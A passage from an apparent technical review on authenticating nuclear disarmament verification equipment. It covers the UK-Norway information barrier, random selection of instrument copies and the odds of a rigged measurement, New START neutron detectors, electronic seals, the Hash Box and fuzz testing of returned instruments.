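Confidence fell from high in 2009 to low in 2010, even though nobody had authenticated the equipment in either exercise. The main change was the host's behaviour. Much of the confidence reported in 2009 therefore probably came from Torland's cooperation, and a host that intended to cheat would have every reason to be just as cooperative.

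### Measuring real plutonium

The partners built a second system in 2010, and by May 2011 the plutonium version was nearly finished. This version checks that plutonium is present and that the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeds an agreed threshold. Slides by Chambers (2020), a British foreign ministry official, label both isotopes in the region around 600 keV.

In 2010 the partners also hoped to test for a minimum mass, but the device they described in 2015 checked only the presence of plutonium and its isotopic ratio. Without a mass threshold, even a small piece of weapon-grade plutonium could pass for a pit. Joint design does not prevent this, because the instrument would be working as both sides had agreed.

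In autumn 2012 the team took the barrier to Dounreay, a licensed nuclear site in Scotland, and measured plutonium samples that weighed a few hundred grams each and covered a range of isotopic ratios. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards authority, were present. The team then modified the barrier to make its results more accurate, and in 2014 tested the improved analysis on internationally recognised plutonium standards. Norway and the United Kingdom used the results to evaluate how often the barrier would wrongly pass or fail a sample in the laboratory, but their 2015 paper gives no error rates.

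They were more concerned about how to interpret a light when nobody can tell the inspector the true ratio. A simple model shows the difficulty. Suppose that repeated readings of one item are normally distributed around its true ratio *r* with standard deviation *σ*, and that the light turns green when the reading is above the threshold *T*. The chance of a green light is then Φ((*r* − *T*)/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An item exactly at the threshold passes half the time. An item one standard deviation above it passes 84 percent of the time, and an item one standard deviation below it passes 16 percent of the time.

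Tests on known samples can establish *σ*, but the inspector also needs *r* to work out how likely an error is, and the exact ratio may be secret. Repeating the measurement would help the inspector but alarm the host, because the share of green readings could reveal the ratio that the barrier is supposed to hide. If 84 of 100 readings came up green, for example, the inspector could infer that the true ratio was about one standard deviation above the threshold.

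The partners also used the device to compare two ways of writing software that someone else must check. One version was in Ada and the other in assembly code, and both carried out the same mathematical analysis. Ada is a high-level language that people can read fairly easily, but the inspector must also trust or examine the compiler. Assembly code corresponds closely to the machine's own instructions and needs only a simple translation program, but it takes much more work to read. The 2015 paper does not say which version was easier to authenticate.

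### Studying confidence with students

The exercises left the partners unsure what inspectors meant when they claimed "high confidence" and how much confidence a treaty would need. To study this, they ran further exercises in Norway with King's College London from 2013. The first six involved students from universities in Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The organisers controlled the technical information and the human factors that might affect trust, and collected the students' views through questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and feedback during the exercises.

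King's defined confidence as a judgement based on evidence, and trust as a positive expectation about the other side's motives. Its researchers were still analysing the data in April 2015. In *Disarmament Verification*, Reistad later counted eight exercises and described the study but gave no findings, including any measurements of what raises or lowers inspectors' confidence.

Norway and the United Kingdom observed in the initiative's exercises that inspectors became more confident when they could isolate the weapon and keep track of it, when they understood the site's routines and when the host made an effort to help. Vague or inconsistent information made them less confident. The two governments also warned, much as MacArthur did about joint development, that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake trust in the hosts for confidence in the process.

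### The argument for designing together

In 2010 the partners called joint design essential, because the instrument's only output is a coloured light and neither side can judge that light without knowing how the instrument works. An inspector involved from the start can also object to a hard-to-check component before anyone builds it in, as the American rules for Mayak had recommended. By 2015 the partners wanted the process to end in a thorough specification of the data, the analysis and every aspect of the hardware and software, which would give the inspector a definite standard for checking a finished unit.

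As MacArthur noted, knowing the design does not tell the inspector whether a particular unit is working as agreed. Norway and the United Kingdom accept that authenticating equipment to both sides' satisfaction, and then keeping it under a chain of custody, is elaborate and time-consuming. The two separately built prototypes, which both measured the Odin pit in 2009, help a little, since a disagreement between them would show that something was wrong with at least one. But the host had supplied all the equipment in the area, so in a real inspection the host could have altered both prototypes.

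Random selection of copies would make such tampering riskier, but it cannot reveal a mistake in the design itself, because every copy contains it. The two software versions would not reveal the mistake either if both used the same faulty mathematics. The host knows the design as well as the inspector does, so if its engineers notice a weakness first, they can say nothing and build a hoax item to exploit it.

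Later work on the barrier suggests that this is a practical concern. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*, examined the published algorithm using gamma-ray data collected from plutonium samples during the project. They found discrepancies in how it fitted peaks in the spectrum, and concluded that the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. Each peak sits on top of this background, so subtracting the wrong amount changes the calculated isotopic ratio. Reistad and colleagues also studied how other radioactive sources might be used to spoof the result.

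These findings were preliminary, but they show that basic questions about the method were still unsettled after years of joint work and later tests on real plutonium. They are not evidence that the barrier ever displayed the wrong light. Two of the Norwegian institutions behind the study had belonged to the initiative from the start.

In a follow-up paper, *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021) applied the algorithm to data from spent reactor fuel. Its results agreed well with PC-FRAM, an established isotopic analysis program, apart from some discrepancies that the researchers traced to other radioactive nuclei and to the use of different parts of the spectrum. This is encouraging because spent fuel contains many other radioactive substances that complicate the measurement. But a host trying to deceive the barrier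 could add such substances deliberately.

Both checks were possible because the partners had published the algorithm. Publication would allow the same scrutiny of an instrument that the host had designed alone, so joint design deserves only part of the credit. Joint design also lets the inspector demand openness from the outset and reject parts it cannot examine. This makes it a good foundation for authentication, but it cannot replace checks on the individual unit or review by people who had no hand in the design.

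Britain and Norway are also allies, and neither had any reason to plant a hidden trigger in a research device. Rival states would have to examine each other's design suggestions much more suspiciously, and the project gives little indication of how long that would take or whether they would ever agree.

### What remained unresolved

By 2015 the partners described the barrier as a research tool and expected it to be difficult to use operationally. They had first looked for particular technical solutions, but had come to think that these depended heavily on the treaty, the site and what the host would declare. The risks that authentication must address also depend on the inspection procedure, so engineers cannot settle on a complete set of checks until negotiators have agreed on the procedure.

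The partners had also not solved what they called the *initialisation problem*, how to establish that the first item a host presents is the weapon it has declared. Documents about the item's history could help, but the partners thought they had limited value without supporting measurements. At a workshop in London in December 2011, delegates from twelve non-nuclear states and the United States had broadly agreed that equipment both sides could trust still needed major technological development.

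The algorithm appeared on the initiative's website, and the two countries planned to publish detailed technical reports later in 2015. They also looked for more partners and later worked in a four-nation group, the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership.

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) judged that almost thirty years of research had not produced a viable and widely accepted information barrier. They noted that it had been difficult to show that the prototypes contained no hidden switches or side channels (unintended routes by which data can leak). A year later, Chambers was still calling for new approaches that used technologies simple enough to trust.

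## Random selection of copies for use and for destructive inspection

An inspector who has helped to design an instrument still cannot open the unit that will measure the warhead, because private access would undo the host's certification. Random selection works around this. The parties produce several identical copies, and the inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes others home to pull apart. What the inspector finds in those is evidence about the one used. Kouzes and colleagues recommended the technique in 2001, and the British and Norwegian teams tried it on seals. In 2012 MacArthur and colleagues at Los Alamos developed a complete procedure based on it, intended to settle who handles the instrument last.

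### The Los Alamos procedure

The procedure has six steps:

1. *Joint development.* Both sides design the instrument, share the building and testing as far as they can, and each keep a reference copy.
2. *Certification.* The host examines several finished copies and satisfies itself that none of them can reveal secrets.
3. *Random selection.* The inspector picks one certified copy for the visit and at least one more to take home. Any others go into storage under both sides' seals, as spares.
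4. *Laboratory examination.* The inspector studies the copy it took home, with whatever tests it likes.
5. *Functional testing.* Both sides test the chosen copy together in the host's building, probably shortly before the measurement.
6. *Use.* The chosen copy measures the declared items.

Joint development reassures both sides, and certification reassures the host. Random selection, laboratory examination and functional testing reassure the inspector, although an honest host also wants an instrument that works.

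*Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, a 2010 conference paper by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind the draw. An inspector with enough time and access could reverse-engineer the hardware and software completely, but a short visit to a weapons site allows neither. The draw moves the examination to a building the inspector controls, though it authenticates nothing by itself. The simplest check in that building is whether the copy exactly matches the agreed design. Tolk notes that the tests are often destructive and that the tested copy never goes back into service.

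In the 2010 paper, the laboratory work takes place "at a later date". If the inspector finds a hidden trigger a month after the visit, the host may already have dismantled the items that the suspect instrument passed. The parties could avoid this by keeping the measured items under seal until the laboratory reports its results, but this would slow the schedule.

Functional testing adds less assurance than its place in the procedure suggests. Testers normally check an instrument with a source that its designer did not know about and that the instrument has no data on. Here the realistic sources are several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and they must stay in the host's building. MacArthur and colleagues think the parties could create standards that the host owns and the inspector trusts, though not easily. They find it hard to see how anyone could put one into the instrument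 without the host knowing which it was. They also knew of no comprehensive study of what testing a host might allow. The test can show that the chosen copy survived storage and transport, but it would not reveal a well-made hidden trigger.

### Why the host must finish its checks before the draw

If the host were allowed to inspect the chosen copy in private again, to make sure that the inspector had added nothing, it would know which copy was going to measure the warhead. It could plant a trigger only in that copy, and the laboratory would find nothing wrong with the copies it received. Under Brotz's rule of last sole control, the inspector would again have to trust a host-built machine.

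The host therefore certifies every copy before anyone knows which will be used and which will be destructively inspected, and has no private access to them after the selection. The inspector accepts a matching restriction and never privately opens the copy chosen for use, so its certification stays valid. The inspector can privately examine only a different copy. Evidence from that copy applies to the one in use only if the two were identical when the inspector chose them and remain so.

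This arrangement also suits the two sides' unequal demands, since the host checks every copy and only the inspector has to rely on probability.

### The odds against a rigged measurement

That probability depends on the number of copies (*n*), the number the host has rigged (*k*) and the number the inspector takes apart (*m*). The host can rig copies during certification, when it has them to itself. We assume for now that the draw is fair, that nobody touches the copies afterwards, and that the laboratory never misses a rigged copy.

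For the host to get away with it, the copy in use has to be rigged, which has probability *k*/*n*. All the copies in the laboratory also have to be clean. Once the inspector has set aside a rigged copy for use, *n* − 1 copies remain, of which *n* − *k* are clean. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, the chance that all *m* examined copies are clean is C(*n* − *k*, *m*)/C(*n* − 1, *m*). The probability of an undetected rigged measurement is the product:

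P = (*k*/*n*) × C(*n* − *k*, *m*)/C(*n* − 1, *m*)

The table gives the results for ten copies. The first figure in each cell is the chance of an undetected rigged measurement, and the second is the chance that the laboratory finds at least one rigged copy.

| Copies rigged | 1 taken apart | 3 taken apart | 5 taken apart | 8 taken apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% / 10% | 10% / 30% | 10% / 50% | 10% / 80% |
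| 2 | 17.8% / 20% | 13.3% / 53.3% | 8.9% / 77.8% | 2.2% / 97.8% |
| 3 | 23.3% / 30% | 12.5% / 70.8% | 5% / 91.7% | 0% / 100% |
| 5 | 27.8% / 50% | 6% / 91.7% | 0.4% / 99.6% | 0% / 100% |

If the inspector takes only one copy home to dismantle, the host does best to rig half of the copies, which gives it a 28 percent chance of success. If the inspector dismantles more, rigging half of them soon has little chance of working. When the inspector dismantles eight, a host that rigs two succeeds about 2.2 percent of the time.

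Inspecting more copies does not improve the top row. If the host has rigged a single copy and the inspector happens to draw it for use, that copy cannot also be in the laboratory, so the inspector finds nothing however many others are examined. The host's chance of success is 1/*n*, or 10 percent with ten copies. Once the inspector takes apart five or more of the ten, rigging just one is the host's best strategy. Only a larger pool lowers this chance, and reducing it to one percent takes a hundred copies.

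### What the host stands to lose

Taking more copies apart still makes cheating riskier for the host. The laboratory finds a single rigged copy with probability *m*/*n*. If eight of ten copies are taken apart, the host has a 10 percent chance of success, an 80 percent chance of exposure, and a 10 percent chance that the rigged copy remains an unused spare. If the host would gain *G* from success and lose *L* from exposure, it benefits from cheating on average only if *G* is more than *m* times *L*. Taking apart eight copies instead of one therefore raises the gain needed from more than *L* to more than 8*L*.

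Kouzes and colleagues rely on this kind of deterrence, since anyone who tampers with a module knows that the inspector will examine one of the set in private. Repeating the selection strengthens the deterrent. Suppose the inspector starts each visit with ten fresh copies and takes eight apart, and the host rigs one every time. The host has a 20 percent chance of escaping exposure on each visit and a 0.8 percent chance of escaping on all of the first three, though three visits require thirty instruments. If a single draw instead picks the instrument that will measure a hundred warheads, a host whose rigged copy is picked gets all hundred past the inspector.

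It is less clear how much exposure would harm the host. The inspector would find the trigger in its own laboratory with no one from the host present, and the host could reply that the inspector planted it or that it is a manufacturing fault. Opening a second copy, still under both sides' seals, with both sides present would help settle the argument only if the host had rigged that copy too. If the host rigged one copy in ten, the inspector might know it had been cheated but be unable to prove it to anyone else.

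### The cost of copies

Ten complete instruments with germanium detectors and neutron counters would be expensive, and a hundred would probably be unaffordable. MacArthur and colleagues suggest building the instrument from modules and having the inspector select modules rather than whole instruments. Their example is a neutron counter made of six polyethylene slabs that fit together on site, with a germanium detector underneath. The slabs are easier to ship and cheaper to duplicate than a whole counter.

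Selecting modules separately saves less when a machine uses several copies of the same part. If the counter uses six slabs from a pool of sixty, a single rigged slab has a one in ten chance of being in it, the same as if the inspector had chosen among ten whole counters. However, one rigged slab in six may be unable to change the verdict. Separate selection helps most with parts like the processor board, because each instrument needs only one. The treaty parties might well be able to afford a hundred boards, and the board is also the most likely place for a trigger.

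Modules can also be too small. MacArthur and colleagues warn that small items are harder to track during selection, and an inspector who loses sight of a module can no longer confirm that it is the one they chose.

The Los Alamos scientists also had more general doubts. Their 2012 paper says that random selection and the custody it requires, "carried to extremes, can be cumbersome and expensive", and that people often invoke the technique without understanding the practicalities well. It calls for more work on how much each extra copy adds to confidence. The formula above can be used to calculate part of this for an idealised draw, but it does not include the cost of guarding the copies. Slides that MacArthur and colleagues prepared for the same conference call the selection itself the tip of the iceberg, which suggests that guarding the copies is the larger part of the job.

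### When the inspector supplies the copies

The roles can also be reversed, with the inspector supplying the copies and the host taking them apart to look for spying equipment. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, propose this for a measurement method developed at MIT. The inspector provides *n* copies of the instrument, the host may check *n* − 2 of them invasively, and the parties use the remaining two interchangeably. Engel and Danagoulian give the probability that the inspector slips two malicious copies past the host as 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)].

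The formula is correct for exactly two rigged copies. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that the host could leave unopened, and only one is the rigged pair. With ten copies, the inspector succeeds one time in 45, or 2.2 percent.

But an inspector who wanted to spy would have no reason to rig two copies. A single rigged copy survives if it is one of the two that the host leaves intact, which has probability 2/*n*. With ten copies, that is 20 percent, nine times the published figure. The paper assumes "two malicious packages" without explaining why there should be two. One instrument that secretly stored the data from a single warhead would do the damage, and since the parties use the last two copies interchangeably, each is likely to be used. Even if they used only one of the two, chosen at random, the inspector's chance would be 1/*n*, or 10 percent.

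Kowitt and colleagues, including Danagoulian, repeat the formula in a 2026 paper but omit the condition. They present it as a bound on the probability of "an undetected malicious substitution", which would naturally include the substitution of one copy, but the formula is wrong in that case. They add that the parties can make the probability as small as they like by increasing *n*. This is also true of the corrected formula, 2/*n*, but it requires many more copies. To reduce the risk to one percent, the parties would need 15 copies under the published formula and 200 under the corrected one, and the host would destroy 198 of those 200.

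The error does not invalidate the MIT method, which uses sampling only as an additional safeguard. The host places a filter of secret composition in the neutron beam, so the instrument never receives undisguised data about the warhead. Engel and Danagoulian expect this to significantly reduce the danger from a rigged instrument. But a host that wants complete confidence would not accept a 20 percent risk, or even a 2.2 percent risk, from an instrument that handles undisguised secret data. Sampling addresses the inspector's concern about deception much better than the host's concern about leaks, because even one leak of a warhead design cannot be undone.

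### Custody between the draw and the measurement

All the figures so far assume that nobody tampers with a copy after the draw. But tampering is most attractive then, because the host knows which copy will be used.

Suppose the host can open and reclose a sealed instrument undetected with probability *q*. It can present ten clean copies, wait for the inspector to choose one for use, and alter only that one. The laboratory finds nothing because the copies it inspects are clean, and the host succeeds with probability *q* whatever *n* and *m* are. With ten copies, a host that rigs before the draw has at most a one-in-ten chance of success. If the seals fail one time in five, the host will attack the seals instead, and the inspector gains nothing by paying for an eleventh copy.

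MacArthur and colleagues divide the guarding between the two sides. The host must keep track of the working copy from certification until the inspection, so that its certification still holds. The inspector must keep track of the same copy from the draw until the inspection, and of the laboratory copy from the draw until it reaches home. Otherwise, a host that had rigged several copies could swap the laboratory copy for a clean one on the way to the airport. In their 2010 paper, they expect the working copy to be harder to protect, particularly if it is a large machine in a host facility far from the border.

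Inspectors cannot simply sit beside the equipment. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2017), which runs the US weapons laboratories, reported on fifteen years of joint verification work with Britain, some of it on real warheads. The exercises were constrained by buildings' operating hours and by limits on how many monitors and escorts could enter. The hosts also aimed to keep out unauthorised equipment, which would include any camera they had not approved. The two governments concluded that monitoring warheads was technically feasible, but listed chain of custody and data authentication among the remaining gaps.

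Kouzes and colleagues point out that a host must defeat a sealed enclosure and the camera watching it at the same time, by two different methods. But the host usually also controls the building's power, lighting and doors, so these two layers of protection are less independent than they appear.

### What the laboratory can miss

Taking a copy apart reveals where it differs from the agreed design, but not mistakes in the design itself, such as the discrepancies researchers later found in the UK-Norway algorithm.

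Laboratory inspection can also miss a deliberate change. Brotz distinguishes between exact and functional comparisons. An exact comparison checks an item against a trusted original, for example by comparing the program in a chip with the approved version bit by bit, and leaves very little room for error. A functional comparison checks whether an item does everything the specification requires and nothing else, as when an inspector compares a finished circuit board with its design. Brotz expects functional comparisons to leave some doubt even when the result is a match, and says that in many cases the tools don't exist yet. He wants researchers to measure each method's error rates by testing it on altered designs and counting how many it detects.

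Modern chips are the hardest case for inspection. Kowitt and colleagues write that current techniques cannot confirm the absence of undeclared logic among millions of transistors about 50 nanometres across. This is hard to reconcile with the 2010 Los Alamos paper, which argued that a small item's complexity matters less once an inspector can take it home. Working at home gives the inspector time and privacy, but these do not help if the laboratory's instruments cannot detect the alteration.

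If the host finds a way to alter the equipment that the laboratory cannot detect, it no longer has any reason to rig only one copy. It can rig all ten, which guarantees that the copy in use is rigged. Examining eight copies instead of one then hardly helps, because the laboratory's method will miss the alteration in every copy.

Inspectors can make such a trick harder to prepare. Tolk recommends "blind buys", anonymous purchases of components that keep an adversary from knowing which ones to alter. He would buy enough processors and memory chips for the whole inspection regime at once, preferably from a single production lot, so that any chip that differs stands out. Blind buying protects only the purchaser, and the protection ends once the other side is alone with the parts.

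### Biased draws and convenient breakdowns

The odds also depend on a random draw, which is easy to arrange if the inspector can bring its own dice. Letting people choose by instinct is unwise, because a host that knows inspectors tend to avoid the ends of a row can put its rigged copy in the middle.

The host also needs the selection to be random. If the inspector's engineers helped to build the copies, they might have hidden something in one of them that certification missed, and an inspector with a free choice would pick that one for use. Both sides therefore need a method that neither can steer. *Publicly Verifiable Nomcom Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2000) describes a way for an internet standards body to make random selections whose fairness anyone can check afterwards. For a draw among ten instruments, each side could write down a secret number and hand it over in a sealed envelope.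 They would then open both envelopes and use the last digit of the sum to select an instrument. Neither side can control the result if it has to fix its own number before seeing the other's.

Spares are a less obvious weakness. Suppose the host has rigged one copy in ten. If the inspector draws a clean one for use, the host can report a fault and have another drawn from the spares, which doubles its overall chance of getting a rigged copy into use from 10 to 20 percent. Instruments do break down, so the inspector cannot treat every fault as fraud. It could insist that any rejected copy go to the laboratory with the others. A reported fault that the laboratory could not reproduce would be suspicious, and several would be very hard to explain.

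### Opening the used copy afterwards

Most of these weaknesses would shrink if the inspector could take apart the instrument that had measured the warhead. A single rigged copy could no longer escape inspection by being the one chosen for use, which would remove the 1/*n* floor on the chance of missing it. The inspector would also catch tampering after the draw, provided the laboratory could detect the alteration and it had not erased itself. Design flaws would remain.

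The host objects to handing over a used machine because it has handled secrets, and Tolk's rules allow this objection. The Los Alamos scientists value random selection because it spares the host a request to do so. The host could hand the machine over safely if it were certain that the machine held nothing when switched off, but it cannot be certain. If the inspector had hidden a memory chip that certification missed, a final examination at home would let the inspector collect the chip's contents.

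The compromise between Britain and Norway exempts from inspection the module that processed the data, which an inspector would most want to see. Engel and Danagoulian list the validation of instruments before and after measurement as a point for treaty partners to negotiate. The partners may find it easier to agree on this for Engel and Danagoulian's instruments, because the data in them are already disguised. If an instrument has handled raw data, the inspector's remaining protection is the seal on its casing. Tolk advises saving the best available seals for machines that nobody will be allowed to open again.

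## Inspector-supplied equipment after the host has handled it

An inspector that brings its own instrument knows who built it, but the host will insist on examining the instrument and will often store it between visits. Under Brotz's rule of last sole control, the instrument may then count as host-provided. New START had detailed procedures for this situation, but only for simple neutron counters. Researchers have since looked for more thorough tests of returned equipment and for ways to protect data from equipment the host has handled.

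### New START's neutron counters

The American set contained two helium-3 neutron detectors built at Sandia National Laboratories, two electronic counters and a small calibration source that emitted about 3,000 neutrons a second. The host could use the detectors to show that an object on a missile or bomber was not a warhead.

Before the first inspection with a new model, the inspecting side had to give the host one specimen of each item except the source, to examine or buy. The host had 30 days to accept or refuse it, so a new model had to arrive about a month before the inspection. A text from the first START treaty's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission set a very similar rule. Hosts did accept new models, and *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) describes the first use of a new Sandia design in Russia. A host that bought the specimen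 could take it apart and would know the design thoroughly before handling a working set.

The working sets went to the point of entry, where the inspecting side could keep up to three. The host had eight hours to examine them and could partly disassemble them, without damage, while the inspecting side's representatives watched. The sets then stayed in a secure building in the host's country, inside tamper-proof containers supplied by the inspecting side. On each visit, the inspectors checked the containers, picked one set and had up to four hours to test it. If every container had been tampered with, the inspectors could use a spare set they had brought, which the host had also examined.

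For the test, inspectors took two background readings with the source at least three metres away, then two readings with the source touching the detector. They subtracted the background and divided by the counting time and the source's known output to get the detector's sensitivity. This had to be within 15 percent of the laboratory value marked on the detector.

At the inspection site, the host's escort measured the background at least 50 metres from the missile or bomber. The threshold for the declared object was *B* + 4√*B*, where *B* was the average background count, so a background of 100 gave a threshold of 140. A count of *B* normally varies by about √*B*, so a harmless object would rarely exceed the threshold.

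To pass off a warhead as something else, a host would need the detector to read low. The calibration source would expose a dead or badly weakened detector, and small errors hardly mattered when inspectors only had to tell whether an object stood out from the background. Testing was weaker if the parties agreed to use the host's detectors. After the first check, inspectors could normally use a neutron source only once every two years, and otherwise just compared background readings.

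Vavrek and colleagues point out that this routine involved little or no testing of the counter's internal software for tampering. They expect a treaty that involves measuring warheads directly to need much stricter checks. In such a measurement, an instrument that added 10 percent to the count could hide the removal of a tenth of the nuclear material.

### Why functional tests miss hidden triggers

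The routine check under New START was a *functional test*, in which the tester gives the instrument a known input and checks the output. According to Brotz, each side has to establish that the equipment performs the agreed functions and that it has no others. A functional test is good evidence of the first but weak evidence of the second, because it covers only the conditions the tester tried.

A hidden trigger can depend on anything the instrument registers, such as the date, the strength of the radiation or the kind of material. Vavrek and colleagues compare such triggers to the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which the cars' software detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test.

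Varying the test conditions at random makes the inspector more likely to set off a trigger. If the trigger responds to a fraction *f* of the settings the inspector might choose, the chance that *N* random tests all miss it is (1 − *f*)^*N*. With 100 tests, that chance is practically zero if *f* is one third, 37 percent if *f* is one percent, and 90 percent if *f* is a tenth of a percent. In the last case, reaching a 95 percent chance of setting off the trigger would take about 25 hours at 30 seconds a test. If the trigger depends on something the inspector never varies, *f* is zero and no number of tests will set it off.

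The *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report* (Marleau 2025) describes a Sandia functional test for instruments that compare two objects through a rotating mask. The inspectors choose the mask's angle and the distance of a neutron source kept in joint custody. The host's staff set up both, and the inspectors check the count against the value they expect. A host that had prepared one convincing count in advance would probably fail, because it wouldn't know which count the inspectors would expect. The test would still miss a trigger that doesn't respond to neutron test sources.

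### A foreign seal at Y-12

Norway, Sweden, Britain and the United States have studied inspector-supplied equipment through the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, which they launched in 2015, according to the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace. The partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018) describes the work as continuing the UK-Norway Initiative and earlier British-American exercises. The Quad began with a role-played inspection, covered in *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (2019), that focused more on verification than on authenticating equipment. In another exercise, about 40 people used a mock weapons plant in a Sandia building that was no longer in daily use, according to the Norwegian Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority.

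In June 2022 the partners turned to equipment in a demonstration at a real plant, the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee. They wanted to find out how the host's certification procedures would affect the inspectors' ability to authenticate the data (Brotz, Connolly and colleagues, 2023, *2022 Data Authentication Demonstration*). One of the three foreign partners supplied the device. Under constraints meant to represent those of a disarmament inspection, Y-12, as host, had to satisfy itself that the device was safe and secure.

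The device was a wired Chain of Custody Item Monitor (CoCIM), a fibre-optic electronic seal designed at Sandia. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes how this type of device protects its data. The device digitally signs every message with a private key stored inside its casing. Each message also carries a number one higher than the last, so inspectors can see if any are missing or repeated. If the device detects tampering with the casing, it destroys the key.

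Anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures but cannot produce new ones. The slides also show a simpler scheme in which the device and the receiver share one secret key. It is less suitable if both treaty partners want to check the data, because a host that held the key could forge messages as well as read them.

If the device signs its data, the inspector can let the data pass through the host's cables and computers, because the inspector would detect any change. But a signature proves only that a message came from the holder of the key and has not changed since it was signed. If the host altered the device before the key was installed, or caused its sensor to give false readings, the device would put valid signatures on false data.

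Certification makes tampering by the host harder to rule out. The host wants to look inside the casing, but opening it destroys the key. The host could examine a different copy, but that again raises the question of whether the two copies are identical. Or it could open the actual device before anyone has created a key, but the inspectors would then have to authenticate the device again. In their public summary, the partners do not say how confident either side was at the end.

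The trial was easier than a real inspection in two respects. First, the device was a seal, which detects whether someone has opened a container, so it needed no information barrier to hide a warhead's spectrum. Second, an American laboratory had designed it, so the host's country already had the drawings, even though a foreign partner delivered the device. Hosts would be far more suspicious of a Russian seal at Y-12 or an American one at Sarov.

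### The Hash Box

The host will want to review photographs and access logs, and perhaps withhold some, before the inspectors take them home. The inspectors then need to know that the host did not alter the files it released. To let them check this, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has developed a prototype for the Quad, based on a method that Robert Hughes of AWE proposed in 2021. The prototype costs around $100, according to *The Hash Box* by Hughes, Boydston and colleagues.

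A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. The Hash Box reads a memory card from the inspectors' camera, calculates a 32-byte hash for each file, sorts the hashes numerically and hashes the sorted list. The result, the *root hash*, appears on a small screen, and both sides write it down.

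The host can then take the card away, review it, and give the inspectors a new card with the files it is willing to release and the hashes of those it has withheld. The inspectors calculate the hashes of the released files on their own computer, add the ones supplied by the host, and recompute the root hash. If it matches the number they wrote down, the released files are unchanged and the host has accounted for every withheld file.

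The prototype passed three simple trials. The computer reproduced the root hash from the full set of files, and did so again when one file was missing but its hash was present. In the third trial, the developers drew a small red circle on a jacket lapel in one photograph, and the root hash no longer matched.

The host can still withhold the one photograph that matters, but the inspectors will know that something is missing. The method also does not prove that the camera recorded the scene correctly. The prototype leaves file names out of the calculation, so a host could swap the names of two photographs of similar seals, although any date and location stored inside the files would still reveal the swap. Hughes and colleagues say that names could be included if they matter.

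The hashes also pose a small risk to the host, because an inspector could guess the contents of a withheld file, hash the guess and see whether the two hashes match. A photograph has far too many possible versions to guess, but a short access log with a few names and times might be guessable. Adding a secret random number to each file before hashing it would prevent this.

Both sides have to trust the box. It runs on a slow microcontroller, chosen to leave little room for hidden functions, and its program fills only about a quarter of the chip's 128 kilobytes of program memory. After use, the party that supplied the box gives it to the other party, which can take it apart. The box costs $100, so this is affordable after every inspection. It also removes the main weakness of random selection, which was that nobody could open the copy that was used. It works best when the inspectors supply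 the box, because the host then keeps it. If the host supplies it, the inspectors take home a device that read every photograph before the host reviewed any.

Hughes and colleagues also want the box to calculate and display a hash of its own program, to identify it. This alone would be worthless, since everyone knows the correct hash in advance and a rigged program could simply display it. They therefore plan to add 32 switches so that an inspector can enter a number, which the box will place in front of the program before hashing it. There are about 4.3 billion possible numbers, and storing the correct hash for each would take some 137 gigabytes, about a million times the chip's program memory.

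A rigged program might still produce the correct hash by calculating it from a clean copy of the original program stored in unused memory. The developers are considering filling that memory with pseudorandom numbers to leave no room for a copy. If they do, the hash would have to cover those numbers too, or someone could overwrite them unnoticed.

### The host's hardware and the inspector's program

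The Hash Box never handles a warhead's radiation data, so the parties still need an information barrier for that data. Under one proposal, the two sides would supply different parts of the barrier, so neither would have to accept a complete machine from the other.

*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) builds on the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), an American project more than 20 years old. TRIS had a "red" side that processed the secret data and a "black" side that received and displayed only the harmless result. In the new design, the host supplies the red hardware and the inspector supplies the firmware, the program stored on its chips. Each party also brings its own black side.

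The host can be fairly sure that hardware it built contains no foreign transmitter or hidden memory. The inspector knows that its own program does the calculation and its own equipment displays the result. Having the host build the hardware and the inspector write the program also suits the available tools, because the host can compare the firmware on the chips with an approved copy bit by bit, but no comparable check exists for the hardware of a complicated chip.

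The inspector has the harder task, because its firmware runs on a processor that the host chose and may have altered. If that processor executes instructions incorrectly under some condition, sound firmware will produce a wrong result, and both black sides will display it. The host must make sure that the firmware does not pass secrets out through the permitted result, for example by varying how long it takes to appear. Separate supply therefore works best with a processor simple enough for the inspector to examine.

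### Comparing an instrument with its own past

Vavrek and colleagues, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the universities of Wisconsin and California, ask whether the returned instrument still responds as it did before, rather than what is inside it. Their method comes from software testing, where programmers have fed random inputs, or "fuzz", to programs since the late 1980s to find inputs that make them crash. In *differential* fuzz testing, the tester gives the same random inputs to two versions of a program and looks for differences in the output. Here the two versions are the same instrument before and after the host has handled it.

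The inspector first runs the instrument through a long series of random settings, records the output each time and keeps the series secret. The host then takes the instrument for certification. The two sides make the treaty measurement together, and the host returns the instrument immediately afterwards so the host has no chance to undo any tampering. The inspector then repeats the series and compares the results.

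The advantage of repeating the series is that it tests the software libraries, firmware and detector together, so the inspector doesn't have to know where the host might have interfered. An inspector who checks only the hash of the source code would miss a change to any of these, and all of them can affect the output.

The comparison has to allow for chance, because radioactive decay is random and two honest measurements never match exactly. Each measurement yields a spectrum of 1,024 energy channels. If a channel holds *p* counts the first time and *p*′ the second, the statistic, a modified form of the chi-squared test, is:

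χ²/ν = (1/1,024) × Σ (*p* − *p*′)²/(*p* + *p*′)

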